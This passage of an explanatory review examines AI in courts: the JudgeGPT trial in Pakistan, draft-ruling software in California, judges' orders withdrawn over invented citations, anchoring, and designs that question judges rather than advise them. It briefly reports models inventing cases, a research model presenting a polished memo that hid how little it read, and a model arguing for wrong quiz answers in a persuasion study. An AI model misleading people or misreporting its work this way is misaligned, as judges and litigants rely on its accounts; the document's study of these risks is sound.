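2. The system summarises each side's case, and both sides check that it has understood them.
3. It analyses the claims and the evidence and drafts an award with reasons.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

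The award has no effect until the arbitrator signs, so formally the system only recommends, but it recommends the whole decision and the reasons for it. The association forecast savings in time and cost when it launched the system. Arbitrators charge for their time, so if the system saves a lot of money, they are probably spending much less time on each case. The forecast doesn't show whether the awards are right. To find out, somebody would have to give the same files to several human arbitrators working without the system and see how often they agree with it and with each other.

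The second step is a good idea whatever the quality of the drafts. Parties often don't learn that a human judge has misunderstood their case until they read the judgment, when it's too late to correct her.

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, describe Arbitrus, their company's private arbitration system, as a machine that automates all dispute resolution. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Because they are selling the system, the performance claim needs independent testing.

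### Estonia's "robot judge"

Estonia's "robot judge", the most famous example of a state replacing judges with AI, never existed. In March 2019 the American magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer to design it for small claims of up to €7,000. The parties would upload documents, the AI would decide, and either side could appeal to a human judge.

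Other newspapers and many academic articles repeated the story. In February 2022 the ministry published a denial, saying that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human ones and that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project or even such an ambition. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps in the courts. Ordinary software can work out a deadline or a court fee from a fixed rule.

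### The objections of the 1980s

Rule-based programs stopped at terms like "ordinarily resident" and required the user to interpret them. Language models can apply such terms without the user's help. GPT-5 applied "most significant relationship" as easily as a fixed rule, and Patel and colleagues' models produced numerical estimates of what is "reasonable" that were often close to people's own. The objection that computers can't handle open-ended words is therefore mostly wrong now. But the older programs made the difficulty visible. A user had to notice that Leyla's citizenship depended on her mother's fourteen months in Izmir, while a language model may give only the conclusion that she is British.

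Loevinger's 1949 complaint that lawyers had only words to put into a machine is also much weaker now. The Association's arbitrator reads contracts and invoices as they are, and nobody has to turn past cases into ones and zeros, as D'Amato's regression required. But someone still has to establish the facts. In the tests by Posner and Saran and by Suttle and Lillis, the model received a tidy written account of the facts. In a real trial the two sides dispute what happened, and a witness may be lying. D'Amato left such questions to juries, and documents-only arbitration avoids the problem by taking cases without live witnesses.

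Weizenbaum objected that a computer might reach the right decision on grounds that no human should accept. Posner's modern version is that a model writes plausible reasons, but nobody knows whether those reasons produced the decision. The objection still stands, but it is less damaging now, because Spamann and Kloehn found the same gap between reasons and decisions in federal judges.

Leith's objection that law is a contest has held up best. The language models that Suttle and Lillis tested as judges often decided for the better advocate, and some gave a different decision when the other side spoke first. The conflicting printouts that Leith imagined in court are also possible now. In a breach of contract case, one lawyer could present GPT-5's answer and the other Claude Opus 4.1's.

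## Judges who use language models as assistants, 2023 to 2026

Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, was one of the first to use a language model openly. In January 2023 he ruled that a health insurer could not charge the family of an autistic boy for his therapy, and his judgment included the questions he had asked ChatGPT and its answers. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and held that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, because he had consulted it after making up his mind.

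Newer tools can write a draft from the case file, so the judge may see the software's conclusion before she has reached her own, rather than after, although the draft is still formally a recommendation.

### JudgeGPT

The largest trial of such an assistant took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report results for 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, from 118 district courts. They built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with the academy that trains Pakistan's judges, so they are evaluating their own tool.

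JudgeGPT looks like any other chatbot, but it searches a legal library before it answers:

1. The library holds 128,292 court decisions and 943 statutes, cut into overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
2. When a judge asks a question, the program chooses search terms and ranks the passages by how well their words match.
3. It adds the ten best passages to the question.
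4. One of OpenAI's GPT-4 models writes the answer, with footnotes that open the passages.

Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has been given. This should make invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread a real one. A keyword search for "tenant" can also miss a decision about a "lessee".

Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned the judges to three groups. Every group took a course of six lectures with assignments and a final project.

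| Group | Judges | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | How to use JudgeGPT | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with generic training | 180 | Law and technology in general | 10 | 25 |
| Control group, no JudgeGPT | 182 | Law and technology in general | – | – |

In the targeted course, judges practised using the tool for research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The lecturer warned them about broad legal questions, which are especially likely to produce invented answers. The generic course covered search tools, machine learning and bias in AI. Access alone evidently had little effect, because judges who got the tool without instructions mostly did not use it.

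In a later survey, 55% of the control group said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges, many of whom used ChatGPT or a similar tool.

### Whether the courts got faster

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that in the median district, where about 20% of judges had taken the targeted course, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. They estimate savings of about $38 for every dollar spent on JudgeGPT.

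The researchers reached that estimate by comparing districts, not the three groups, because Pakistan publishes case numbers by district and not by judge. They compared districts by the share of their judges who took the targeted course in March 2024. The latest figures end in December 2024, before the control group had started its course. The researchers assigned enrolled judges to groups at random, but the number who enrolled in each district was not random. Districts with many keen judges may have been speeding up anyway, although the researchers found no link between this share and a district's earlier caseload or size. Their registered plan mentioned backlogs as an aim but did not list resolved cases among the outcomes.

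The effect is also suspiciously large. It implies that training every judge in a district would raise the number of resolved cases by about 32%. Judges in the trial reported deciding roughly 120 cases a month, so each would have to decide eight or nine more every week. But during their first 40 weeks with JudgeGPT, judges with targeted training sent it only about five prompts a week. That seems too few to save the time needed for the extra cases, though the judges may have used other AI tools as well.

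Pakistan's courts closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024, a much bigger change than the one attributed to the training. If the cause of that increase was stronger in districts with many trained judges, it would look like an effect of the training. The summary statistics also appear to contain a mistake, because the share of trained judges averages 1.68 and reaches 48, and a share can't be more than 1. If those numbers went into the calculation, a few extreme districts could account for much of the result, although the result held when the researchers left out each region in turn.

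The trial is therefore good evidence that a course gets judges to use an assistant, and weak evidence that the assistant speeds up courts.

### How the trial measured quality

If judges did decide more cases, they may have decided them less carefully. Mehmood and colleagues looked first at appeals within the district courts, which litigants filed in about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases. Districts where more judges had been trained had a very slightly lower appeal rate. This is reassuring about gross mistakes, but an error leads to an appeal only if a litigant notices it and can afford to contest it. The higher courts take years to rule, so it is too early to know how many of these decisions they will reverse.

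The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments that participants had handed in as coursework. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course and picked the better one. It picked the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, against 42% for the control group. The analysis covered only 259 judges, and one of the two statistical tests did not rule out chance.

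A model may be biased towards prose that another model has polished. As a check, two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs without knowing which judgment came first. They agreed with GPT's choice 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%), so the measure captures something that lawyers recognise as quality.

But the lawyers, like the model, saw only the judgments. If a judge evicts a tenant and her judgment omits the receipt proving he paid the rent, the judgment can be clear, well organised and wrong, and nobody could tell without the case file. The judges also knew they were submitting these texts to a course at their own academy, so they may have taken more care over them than over the other hundred cases they decided that month.

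### Assisted or delegated judgments

Mehmood and colleagues sorted the judges' chats by the role the judge gave the model, to find out how much the judges delegated. On average, 55% of a judge's chats asked for information about the law. In another 17%, the judge had already made the decisions and gave the model a task such as simplifying a finished judgment for the parties. In 18%, the judge delegated the substance, asking the model to decide the case, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts.

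One judge asked JudgeGPT whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Another described a quarrel between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. This fits most of the chats, but nearly one in five involved delegation, which is a lot given that the tool's makers taught most of its users to avoid delegating.

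The answer to a request for information can also decide a case. Another judge asked whether a plaintiff has to appear in person when she files a suit in the family court. If the model wrongly answers yes and the judge believes it, he may turn away a woman with a valid claim, and the chat will still count as a request for information in the log.

The logs also don't show what a judge did with the model's answer. She may ask for a complete opinion, disagree with it and write the opposite. Software that detects AI-written text found more of it in the judgments of judges who had JudgeGPT, but the wording doesn't show who reached the conclusion. A judge may have the model write up a conclusion she reached alone, or put the model's conclusion into her own words. The trial data therefore can't be used to distinguish assisted judgments from delegated ones without a record of what the judge thought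 before she asked.

### What American federal judges report

American federal judges say they delegate much less. LawSites, a legal technology blog, describes a December 2025 survey in which Northwestern University researchers wrote to 502 randomly chosen federal judges and 112 replied. Of those who replied, 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5% used one daily and another 17% weekly.

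| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Drafting letters and other texts not filed in a case | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions or other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

In this sample, 1.8% is two judges. The true figures may be higher, because a judge who has a chatbot write her opinions has good reason to ignore the survey or answer it guardedly. Some judges also didn't know what their staff did. A third of chambers allow staff to use AI, though often only for research, while 20% prohibit it, 18% discourage it, and a quarter have no official policy.

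The most popular tool was the AI research built into Westlaw, a legal database that lawyers used long before language models. The survey report suggests that judges trust it because they know the vendor. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, give reasons to doubt that it deserves this trust. An earlier evaluation, co-written by one of them, found that leading legal research products gave false or invented information between 17% and 33% of the time. In August 2026 they asked Westlaw's tool to compare several states' laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on funding municipal pensions instead, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also made mistakes but did better on at least seven of ten states.

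A judge who asks a language model for research may be taking a bigger risk than she thinks. If the model misses the one precedent that favours the defendant, she may rule against him, even though she wrote every word of the ruling herself.

### Draft rulings in California

The superior courts of Los Angeles County and Riverside County in California are testing software from Learned Hand, a company named after the American judge. They began working with the company in February 2026. The software combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

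In Los Angeles, about six civil judges and their research attorneys have access. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, the software can draft tentative rulings, which California judges often publish before a hearing so that the lawyers know what they have to argue against. Suppose a supermarket asks a judge to throw out a customer's claim over a fall, without a trial. A ruling could then come about like this:

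1. The software reads both sides' filings, which may run to hundreds of pages, and summarises them.
2. It researches the law and drafts a tentative ruling, using samples of the judge's earlier writing to imitate her style.
3. A feature called Deep Verify checks every sentence of the draft against the source it cites. Links let the judge open the page in question.
4. The judge reviews and edits the draft, as the court requires, and publishes it as her tentative ruling.
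5. The lawyers argue at the hearing, and the judge makes her final decision.

The third step helps catch invented cases and quotations, which are easy to find once somebody looks. It helps less with omissions, because a draft can leave out the photograph of the wet floor that the customer's lawyer attached and still be correct in every sentence.

In another task, Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a government agency had properly answered the objections to a decision that had drawn 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes, it produced a polished memorandum with precise citations. They had to inspect its steps to discover that it had opened only the first ten results of each search. A judge who read only the memorandum would have had no reason to suspect that an important objection might be missing.

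It is unclear how far the Los Angeles court has gone in using the software. The court's chief executive said judges use it for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings, but a spokesperson told CalMatters, a news organisation, that the court tests it only on motions judges have already decided and is months or years from adopting it. The contract, worth about $314,000, also allows tests on live cases. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a reprint of the CalMatters report, adds that both courts refused to say whether the parties know about the tests. Their policies require disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who changes a few sentences need not disclose that AI drafted the rest.

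The Riverside court uses the software more cautiously. Seven of its attorneys use it, mainly to write research memos in civil and probate cases, and the court's chief executive says the software does not draft tentative rulings there.

### The comparison with law clerks

The Los Angeles court defends the software by comparing it with law clerks and research attorneys, who have long summarised filings, done research and drafted rulings for judges without anyone saying that they have replaced the judge. The court says it will hold the software to the same standards of accuracy, analysis and neutrality.

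Judges already rely on clerks to draft some of their rulings, but a judge can ask her clerk which arguments he found difficult or whether he left anything out, and he can describe what he did. A model can answer the same questions fluently, but its answer may not be a reliable account of how it produced the draft. A judge also learns over months which of her clerk's habits to watch for, while a new version of a model may make different mistakes from the old one.

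Clerks differ from one another, and a clerk who misunderstands a rule about evidence affects only one judge's cases. According to KFI AM 640, Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, says courts in ten states already use the company's software. One such error in the software could therefore affect thousands of cases in the same direction. Klapper answers that anyone can test software for bias, which is harder to do with people. This could be an advantage, but the company had not published its results when CalMatters reported on the pilots in May 2026.

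Nathan Hochman, the district attorney of Los Angeles County, accepts the comparison with law clerks but draws the opposite conclusion. He says a clerk's proposed result already "greatly influences" the decision when the judge hasn't yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot worries that a draft becomes her reference point even if she doesn't adopt it. If they are right, the courts have had this problem for as long as clerks have written drafts, and the software makes drafting easy enough for the problem to spread to every motion.

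The contract also covers criminal cases, where the stakes would be higher. These include motions to exclude evidence and applications from convicted prisoners who want their cases reopened. The contract would also permit drafts on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners challenge convictions or sentences tainted by racial bias. The court says it has no plans to use the software for these petitions.

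### Orders that judges had to withdraw

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found errors that came from language models. Both judges had rules or procedures that should have prevented the errors.

The first was a decision of 30 June by Julien Neals in New Jersey, in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. The defendants' lawyers wrote to him three weeks later. According to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), they complained that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, quoted words that didn't appear in the decisions cited, and misstated the outcomes of cases. Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Chambers policy prohibited this, but a ban alone doesn't reveal use that an intern fails to disclose. The next safeguard was the chambers' usual review, but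 the draft was issued before anyone had completed it.

The second was a 20 July order by Henry Wingate in Mississippi that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025), the order misquoted state law and referred to people who had nothing to do with the case. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that the draft did not go through the usual review by several lawyers, and that Wingate said it "should have never been docketed".

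Both explanations attribute the errors to a missed review by staff. But both judges signed the final rulings (The Washington Times, 2025), and their signatures, which were supposed to be the last check, didn't stop the errors either. A judge who expects her staff to have checked every citation will probably read a draft for its argument, and these drafts presumably read well enough. In both cases the parties' lawyers found the mistakes, because they knew the record and had a strong reason to look.

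Judge Neals banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers, which other judges and law professors criticised as an overreaction. Judge Wingate now requires a second independent review and printed copies of every cited case, according to Particle News' *Judges acknowledge AI driven errors in court orders after Grassley inquiry*. The printed copies are probably the better safeguard, since they work whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

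A draft with false citations can also come from outside the court. In many American courts, the winning lawyer writes the order and the judge signs it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order written by the husband's lawyer that relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had invented the cases. The lawyer had a duty to read the cases she cited, and the judge, who was the second check, apparently trusted that she had.

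The survey of federal judges describes a clerk who wrote a memo for her judge and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases the AI memo cited, 10 were fake. The fake citations did no harm because she had already done the work herself.

### Reviewing an argument instead of forming one

Invented cases are embarrassing, but better software and printed copies of the cited cases can eliminate most of them. A draft whose citations are all real may be more dangerous, because it contains both a recommendation and the reasons for it.

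A risk score comes without reasons. Under *Loomis*, a judge who reads "high risk" and wants to send someone to prison still has to find her own reasons, and while looking for them she may notice that she has none. A draft ruling from a language model already contains reasons, so she only has to decide whether they are acceptable. That is a much easier test to pass than whether they are the best reasons or whether the other side has better ones.

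Language models can argue either side of a hard case, as they did for Suttle and Lillis. A judge who has read one persuasive draft doesn't know whether a second run would have produced an equally persuasive one for the other side.

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem called anchoring, in which a person who sees a number or an answer first tends to stay close to it. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German lawyers, most of them junior, rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter, though they knew the roll had nothing to do with the case. Those who rolled a three chose about five months on average, and those who rolled a nine chose almost eight months.

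Seeing a risk score, however, changed few decisions in Wisconsin and Utah, so a judge with firm views can resist an anchor. A draft ruling is probably harder to resist than a score because it gives reasons for its conclusion, and harder than a dice roll because it is usually worth reading. But people in these experiments saw only a number or a short recommendation, not a finished ruling, so the size of a draft's effect is a guess.

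Los Angeles could measure how well judges' review catches bad AI drafts by using the motions it says it already uses for tests. Judges who haven't seen the motions could decide half of them with a draft and half without, and some of the drafts could deliberately argue for the weaker side. If judges sign those drafts as readily as the others, their review isn't catching bad drafts.

As with a risk score, a judge could write down her own conclusion before seeing the software's output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. But a radiologist can look at an image in a minute, while a judge would have to read several hundred pages before forming a view, and courts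 are considering the software because their judges don't have time to do that.

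## AI that questions a judgement instead of supplying one, 2021 to 2026

An AI draft can anchor a judge only if she asks for one. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, also uses AI to question her own thinking. She gives it standing instructions to pause and make her reflect, but finds that this works inconsistently and depends on her remembering to ask. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Invisible Judgments*, therefore proposes software with checkpoints built in:

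- Before offering any help, it asks the judge to describe the issue, then shows her wording beside the parties'. If hers repeats one brief almost word for word, she may have adopted that side's view without noticing.
- It records which way she leans after her first reading and shows her this again later.
- It looks for patterns in her past decisions, such as relying on the same authority too often.
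- It points out facts she seems to be assuming, and whether the record supports them.

None of these checkpoints proposes a result. Dominguez Braswell has no evidence yet that they would improve decisions, and writes that they should be tested first. Researchers have tested simpler designs, mostly on people recruited online rather than judges or detectives.

### Bluster and Prudence

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you mention. Most decision support works like Bluster. Miller, a computer scientist, wants it to work like Prudence, and calls this approach "evaluative AI".

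In his main example, a doctor examines a patch of skin that could be any of seven things, and the program highlights the three most likely. When she selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the program shows that the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. She can then check melanoma in the same way, and she makes the diagnosis herself. The program still makes a limited recommendation, because highlighting three possibilities steers her away from the other four.

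Keppens and Schafer's scenario generator came up with explanations itself, whereas Miller leaves most of that to the user. This is a weakness if a detective can think of only one explanation, so Miller also allows the program to add some. But he does not think an early theory is necessarily harmful. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

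When Miller described the two friends, Bluster and Prudence, at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but none of them had yet had to do the extra work that Prudence requires.

### Making people commit first

Hospitals have long used cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think. A doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before she accepts a diagnosis. In the simplest version with AI, she has to record her own answer before she sees the machine's.

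Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 crowd workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. These three forcing designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

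| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the success rate, but people with no AI did much better. Across all meals, forcing made no difference. Participants who were more reluctant to accept the AI's mistakes apparently also rejected some of its correct suggestions. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output showed the same pattern.

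Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others, and judges probably enjoy it more than the average crowd worker, though perhaps not when they are tired.

Cognitive forcing has not worked everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence in psychiatry, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. That task is much closer to a bail decision than choosing ingredients is. Miller's objection is more basic: cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. The person still gets one recommendation and the reasons for it, with no help in considering any other answer.

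### Evidence without a recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, removed the recommendation altogether. They asked 302 people recruited online whether houses had a low, medium or high price. For each fact $x$ about a house and each possible price $h$, a program calculated the weight of evidence:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

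This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the quantity that DNA software reports. Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are in a poor location, compared with 20% of other houses. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so a poor location supports a low price. A feature with a ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm and counts against a low price.

One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence on that price. Another saw the evidence on all three prices but no prediction.

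| | Prediction shown | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Participants who saw only the evidence also gave somewhat more accurate probabilities and took no more time. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the program was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people trust the program less. If the program had been right about 90% of houses and people had behaved the same way, the group that saw its prediction would have been right about at least 0.9 × 82% = 74% of them. The evidence-only group would have been right about at most 0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 47% = 73%, even if everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction had found the correct price. Withholding the recommendation helps most when the program is often wrong,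 and a court may not know the program's error rate.

People could also work out the program's recommendation by adding up the weights of the evidence, because the program predicts the price with the highest total weight if all three prices are equally likely at the start. For one house, everyone chose a medium price because all the evidence supported it and some counted strongly against a high price, but the actual price was high.

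Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for a subtler effect, whether a recommendation makes people accept weaker evidence. They showed 290 people recruited online sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. It was a stand-in for a forensic analyst deciding whether a suspect matches. They used two measures:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

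$H$ is the share of true matches that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones she accepts, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. An analyst who accepts 80% of true matches and 20% of false ones has $d' = 1.68$ and $c = 0$. Another, who accepts 90% and 35%, has $d' = 1.67$ and $c = -0.45$. They are about equally good at telling true matches from false ones, but the second, whose $c$ is lower, needs less evidence to say yes and will accuse more innocent people.

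Accuracy was about the same in every group. Compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered $c$ by 0.19, or by 0.34 if it came with an explanation. When people could explore alternatives alongside a recommendation, $c$ still fell by 0.21. A draft ruling that includes a section of counterarguments may therefore still anchor the judge.

People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had a $c$ only 0.09 lower than people without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 could also be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.06. Participants without AI were also very reluctant to say yes, so a lower threshold was not clearly worse for them. The design without a recommendation was also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

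### Devil's advocates

Language models can also argue against what a person or group already believes. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes group decisions in which a model played devil's advocate, and junior members who disagreed with the others felt less isolated. "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion," one said. The junior members thought the model had only a subtle effect on the group's decisions, and another participant would rather have saved the energy.

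Feeling less isolated could matter to a junior police officer who may doubt the theory of the case but not want to contradict her sergeant. A list of hypotheses does not relieve that pressure. However, a chatbot is even easier for a sergeant to overrule than a junior officer is.

In a debate, the person deciding hears an advocate for each side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an online experiment that compared debate with group discussion and with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for one answer. Its title states the main finding. A judge using debate would ask for the best argument for each party instead of one draft. HYPO did something similar for trade secrets in the 1980s.

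It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to courts. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) reviews earlier work with language models and notes that most of the studies used simple or generic tasks.

### Explanations without a knowledge base

Somebody had to write every fragment for Keppens and Schafer's program, and this was the most laborious part of the older systems. A detective can now skip this step by describing John Doe's bruises to a language model in ordinary words and asking for ten explanations, which may well include the bar fight that the program could not suggest. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Pareschi in which GPT-based assistants suggested how a crime might have happened. Investigators found some of the suggestions new and worth exploring, even if they later proved wrong. Other experiments found that useful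 ideas often came mixed with irrelevant ones.

The older program also kept contradictory assumptions apart and found every explanation that its fragments allowed. A language model may suggest in a single explanation both that John was alone in the house and that a visitor overpowered him there. It may also give a different list if the detective asks again. She can combine several lists, but they may all miss the same idea. With the older program, she could have asked someone to check its fragments for gaps.

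A model's question may also be based on a factual error. In a pilot with photographs of gunshot wounds, ChatGPT-4 was 95% accurate at telling intact skin from injuries, but it misclassified some of the wounds, particularly exit wounds. If it misclassifies an exit wound in the back as an entry wound, it may generate a reasonable-sounding question about how a man could have shot himself from behind, even though the suicide never looked suspicious. The detective can check the photograph herself, but only if she realises that the question depends on it.

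Models may also have a version of the bias they are supposed to correct. Researchers have begun to test them for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a favoured idea. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) is one example of this work.

The scenario generator could not give a verdict, but a language model will usually give one on request. A developer can add hidden instructions to prevent this. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes an example from an experiment on writing emails. The model may ask guiding questions and explain why part of a draft needs work, but it must not write the email or produce a polished answer. A court could similarly instruct its model not to propose rulings. However, the model may not always follow the instructions, and a judge in a hurry can open another chatbot. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan showed that training judges not to delegate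 is not a reliable safeguard either.

### GPT-4o and the firearm examiner

AI that prompts people with questions could be especially useful for forensic testimony, because a judge or lawyer may not know what to ask an expert. A firearm examiner, for example, compares marks on bullets under a microscope and says whether they came from the same gun. In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists advising the American president, reported that researchers had not established that this method was valid. The council found only one properly designed study, and its results were compatible with a false positive rate as high as 1 in 46.

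*Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as a mock juror. In the case it was given, a masked man fires a shot during a failed robbery. Two days later, police stop the defendant's car and take a handgun from him, and an examiner compares it with the bullet. The researchers varied the wording of the examiner's conclusion and whether a defence lawyer cross-examined him. Half the time, they also gave the model the PCAST report. They ran each combination 200 times, producing 5,600 verdicts.

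The model convicted in 9.4% of all runs. In an earlier study, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier's *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, human mock jurors convicted in 50.4% of cases. Pompedda and colleagues see the model's lower rate as a sign that it follows formal standards of evidence more closely than people do.

But three-quarters of the model's runs included the cross-examination, the PCAST report or both. The published counts show how it voted in the remaining quarter, where it had neither:

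| Examiner's conclusion | GPT-4o convicted | People convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 21% |
| Cannot exclude the gun | under 1% | 39% |
| "Complete agreement" of general characteristics | 24% | 55% |
| Match, "more likely than not" | 38% | 60% |
| Match, with no qualification | 49% | 61% |
| Match, to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | about 73% | 55% |
| Match, in the Justice Department's wording | 76% | 62% |

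When no one criticized the evidence, GPT-4o was more cautious than people about weak forensic conclusions but convicted more often than they did on the two most official-sounding ones. Its conviction rate was about 24 percentage points higher for "ballistic certainty" than for a plain match, although the phrase adds no evidence.

Criticism nearly eliminated the model's convictions. With the PCAST report, the model convicted once in 2,800 runs, compared with 524 times without it. With cross-examination, it convicted four times, compared with 521 without it. Garrett and colleagues had found that cross-examination made little difference to people.

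GPT-4o therefore seems to respond to scientific criticism when its prompt includes some. That is valuable, but acquitting almost every time does not show good judgement, and the experiment had no ground truth to show which verdicts were correct. The prompt with the report also described the model as an "expert juror", which may have contributed to the change. The researchers did not test a report that exaggerated the reliability of firearm analysis, so the model may simply follow whatever document it is given.

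GPT-4o decided the case in this study rather than assisting anyone. A safer use would be to give a model the PCAST report and have it suggest questions for the defence lawyer, such as what the examiner's error rate is and who measured it. The lawyer in the experiment asked questions like these, and the examiner claimed that he never made mistakes. The human jurors responded only slightly, which suggests that even very good questions may not change a verdict. Such questions might do more good before the trial, when a judge decides whether to admit the testimony.

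### Whether questions are safer than answers

A program that only asks questions still chooses what to ask about. If it asks a detective three questions about the victim's former husband and none about the neighbour, she will probably spend the week investigating the husband. A model can also deliberately steer people in conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with people taking a quiz and argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. A model that may only ask questions would presumably have less influence than one that can make arguments.

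One remedy is for the detective to write down her own explanations first. The program then adds others and gives evidence for and against all of them, including her favourite. Dominguez Braswell would also restrict a judge's program to what the parties have submitted, because its questions could otherwise lead the judge to issues that neither side has raised. That protects the parties but prevents the program from pointing out something both lawyers missed. An investigator has no such restriction and can benefit more from an unexpected question.

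Weak explanations also take time to check. If a model lists twelve and each takes half a day, the detective spends six working days checking them. Dominguez Braswell wants the software to interrupt only where a question is most likely to change the decision, and Shen and colleagues' ranking of tests had a similar purpose. But an unlikely explanation is occasionally true, and a short list would leave it out. Somebody ranking explanations for the positive explosives tests in the Birmingham case, for example, might have put playing cards near the bottom.

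Plausible objections can also make a person abandon a correct conclusion. Suppose a detective is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a model's objections lead her to drop 4 of her 10 wrong conclusions and 9 of her 90 right ones. She ends up with more mistakes than before, even though she was four times as likely to drop a wrong conclusion as a right one. To break even, she would have to be nine times as likely.

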